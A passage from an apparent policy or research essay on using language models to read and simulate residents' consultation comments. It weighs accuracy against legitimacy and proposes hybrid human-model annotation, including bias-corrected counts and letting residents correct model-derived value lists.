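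More information about real people improves simulations. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) reports that simulated people based on someone's survey answers were more varied than those based on demographics alone. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) lists interviews and training on survey data among the things that help. It also cites a study in which a statistical model with no language model matched the best simulated respondents. A ministry would thus have to survey people to simulate them well, and it could use the survey results directly.

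### A target set by a similar system

Suppose developers use one model to identify the values in a corpus, train a second to follow them, and use a third to check the result. If all three models tend to interpret solidarity as kindness to people nearby, the second will learn the wrong value and the third will fail to flag the error.

Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Gemini choose between the two options in each Reddit dilemma, and all three favoured growth over connection with others. The study didn't test whether this preference also affects how GPT-4o identifies values. But people's own values affect what they see in a post, so researchers should check for the same effect in models.

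Human annotators can share blind spots too, as six young researchers from similar fields probably did. Models at least make it easier to repeat the work. A ministry could have five models draw up lists in an afternoon, using several versions of the instructions, whereas only two groups of people drew up lists for each Axies corpus. Agreement between models would still be weaker evidence than it looks, because Chetvergov and colleagues found eight confusions between values that recurred across models from different developers.

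The circularity is more serious when a model writes the residents' comments as well as reading them. A model that only reads the comments works from evidence it didn't produce, so if it leaves solidarity off the list, anyone can point to the 113 respondents who raised it. When a model also writes the comments, there is no independent evidence to show that a value is missing.

### Accuracy or legitimacy?

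If a model read comments better than any person and predicted every resident's answers perfectly, nobody would need annotators for accuracy. But just as a perfect election forecast doesn't put anyone in office, predicting what residents would accept doesn't mean that they have accepted it.

*Cognitive Digital Twins* (2026) calls this problem "simulation without participation". It warns that officials may prefer simulated publics because real ones are slower, more expensive and more likely to resist. *Habermolt* (2026) adds that people cannot see or correct the simulations that represent them. Residents who take part can change their minds, reject the question or complain afterwards. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) drew on survey data from a South Korean public deliberation and also argues against replacing a public with simulated participants in policy decisions.

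*The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) makes the best case for using language models to simulate people's answers. It argues that simulation should be compared with what would otherwise happen, which may be no consultation at all or one that commercial or political interests have flooded with fake comments. This is a good reason to use simulations when officials would have asked nobody, or to test a draft survey. It doesn't justify replacing a consultation that officials could hold, and a large consultation can be quick. The Dutch ministry heard from about 30,000 people within four weeks.

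Legitimacy is a much weaker reason to keep using human annotators to read the comments. Nobody chose the Axies annotators to represent the public, so in Coyne's terms they supplied evidence and had no authority. If a model reads the comments more accurately, residents are better off with the model, provided someone remains responsible for the result and residents can challenge it. Legitimacy is a stronger reason to keep humans on a citizens' panel that decides which values count, since the panel's decisions matter partly because of who its members are.

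### Dividing the work

Several proposals from 2026 use people for the tasks where they help most. Nakamura and colleagues propose that researchers write the definitions and test them on a small random sample of texts. Several models then label more texts, and people read the ones the models disagree on and improve the definitions. The models disagreed about three times as much on texts the students had disagreed on, so this method directs people's attention to the hard cases. The random sample matters because checking only disagreements can't catch a mistake that every model makes.

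Some comments will stay ambiguous, and Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range to account for them. If 25 per cent of comments clearly express landscape preservation and another 10 per cent might, the council should hear "between 25 and 35 per cent".

People can also correct a model's counts. In the villagers example, suppose annotators label 60 comments and find landscape preservation in 18, while the classifier finds it in 11 of the same 60. The classifier's count is too low by 7 in 60, or 11.7 percentage points. Adding this to its overall figure of 18.5 per cent gives 30.2 per cent, close to the true 30. Yeste and Rosso tested this kind of correction on differences between texts in nine languages. With about 58 labelled documents per language, the corrected counts detected 86 per cent of the clear differences, compared with 49 per cent for uncorrected counts. With about 22, the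 figures were 60 and 51 per cent. Each group needs its own labelled documents, because the classifier makes different mistakes with different groups.

These proposals make the reading more accurate but give the writers no say in it. *Habermolt* describes a system in which people write their own contributions, an AI agent speaks for them while they are away, and they can inspect and correct what it said. A town could let residents correct its list of values in the same way. In the energy consultation, it could have sent each of the 876 participants who explained their choices the values a model found in their comments, and asked what the model got wrong or missed. The annotators could then have spent their time on the replies, starting with any value that residents repeatedly added but the model never found.
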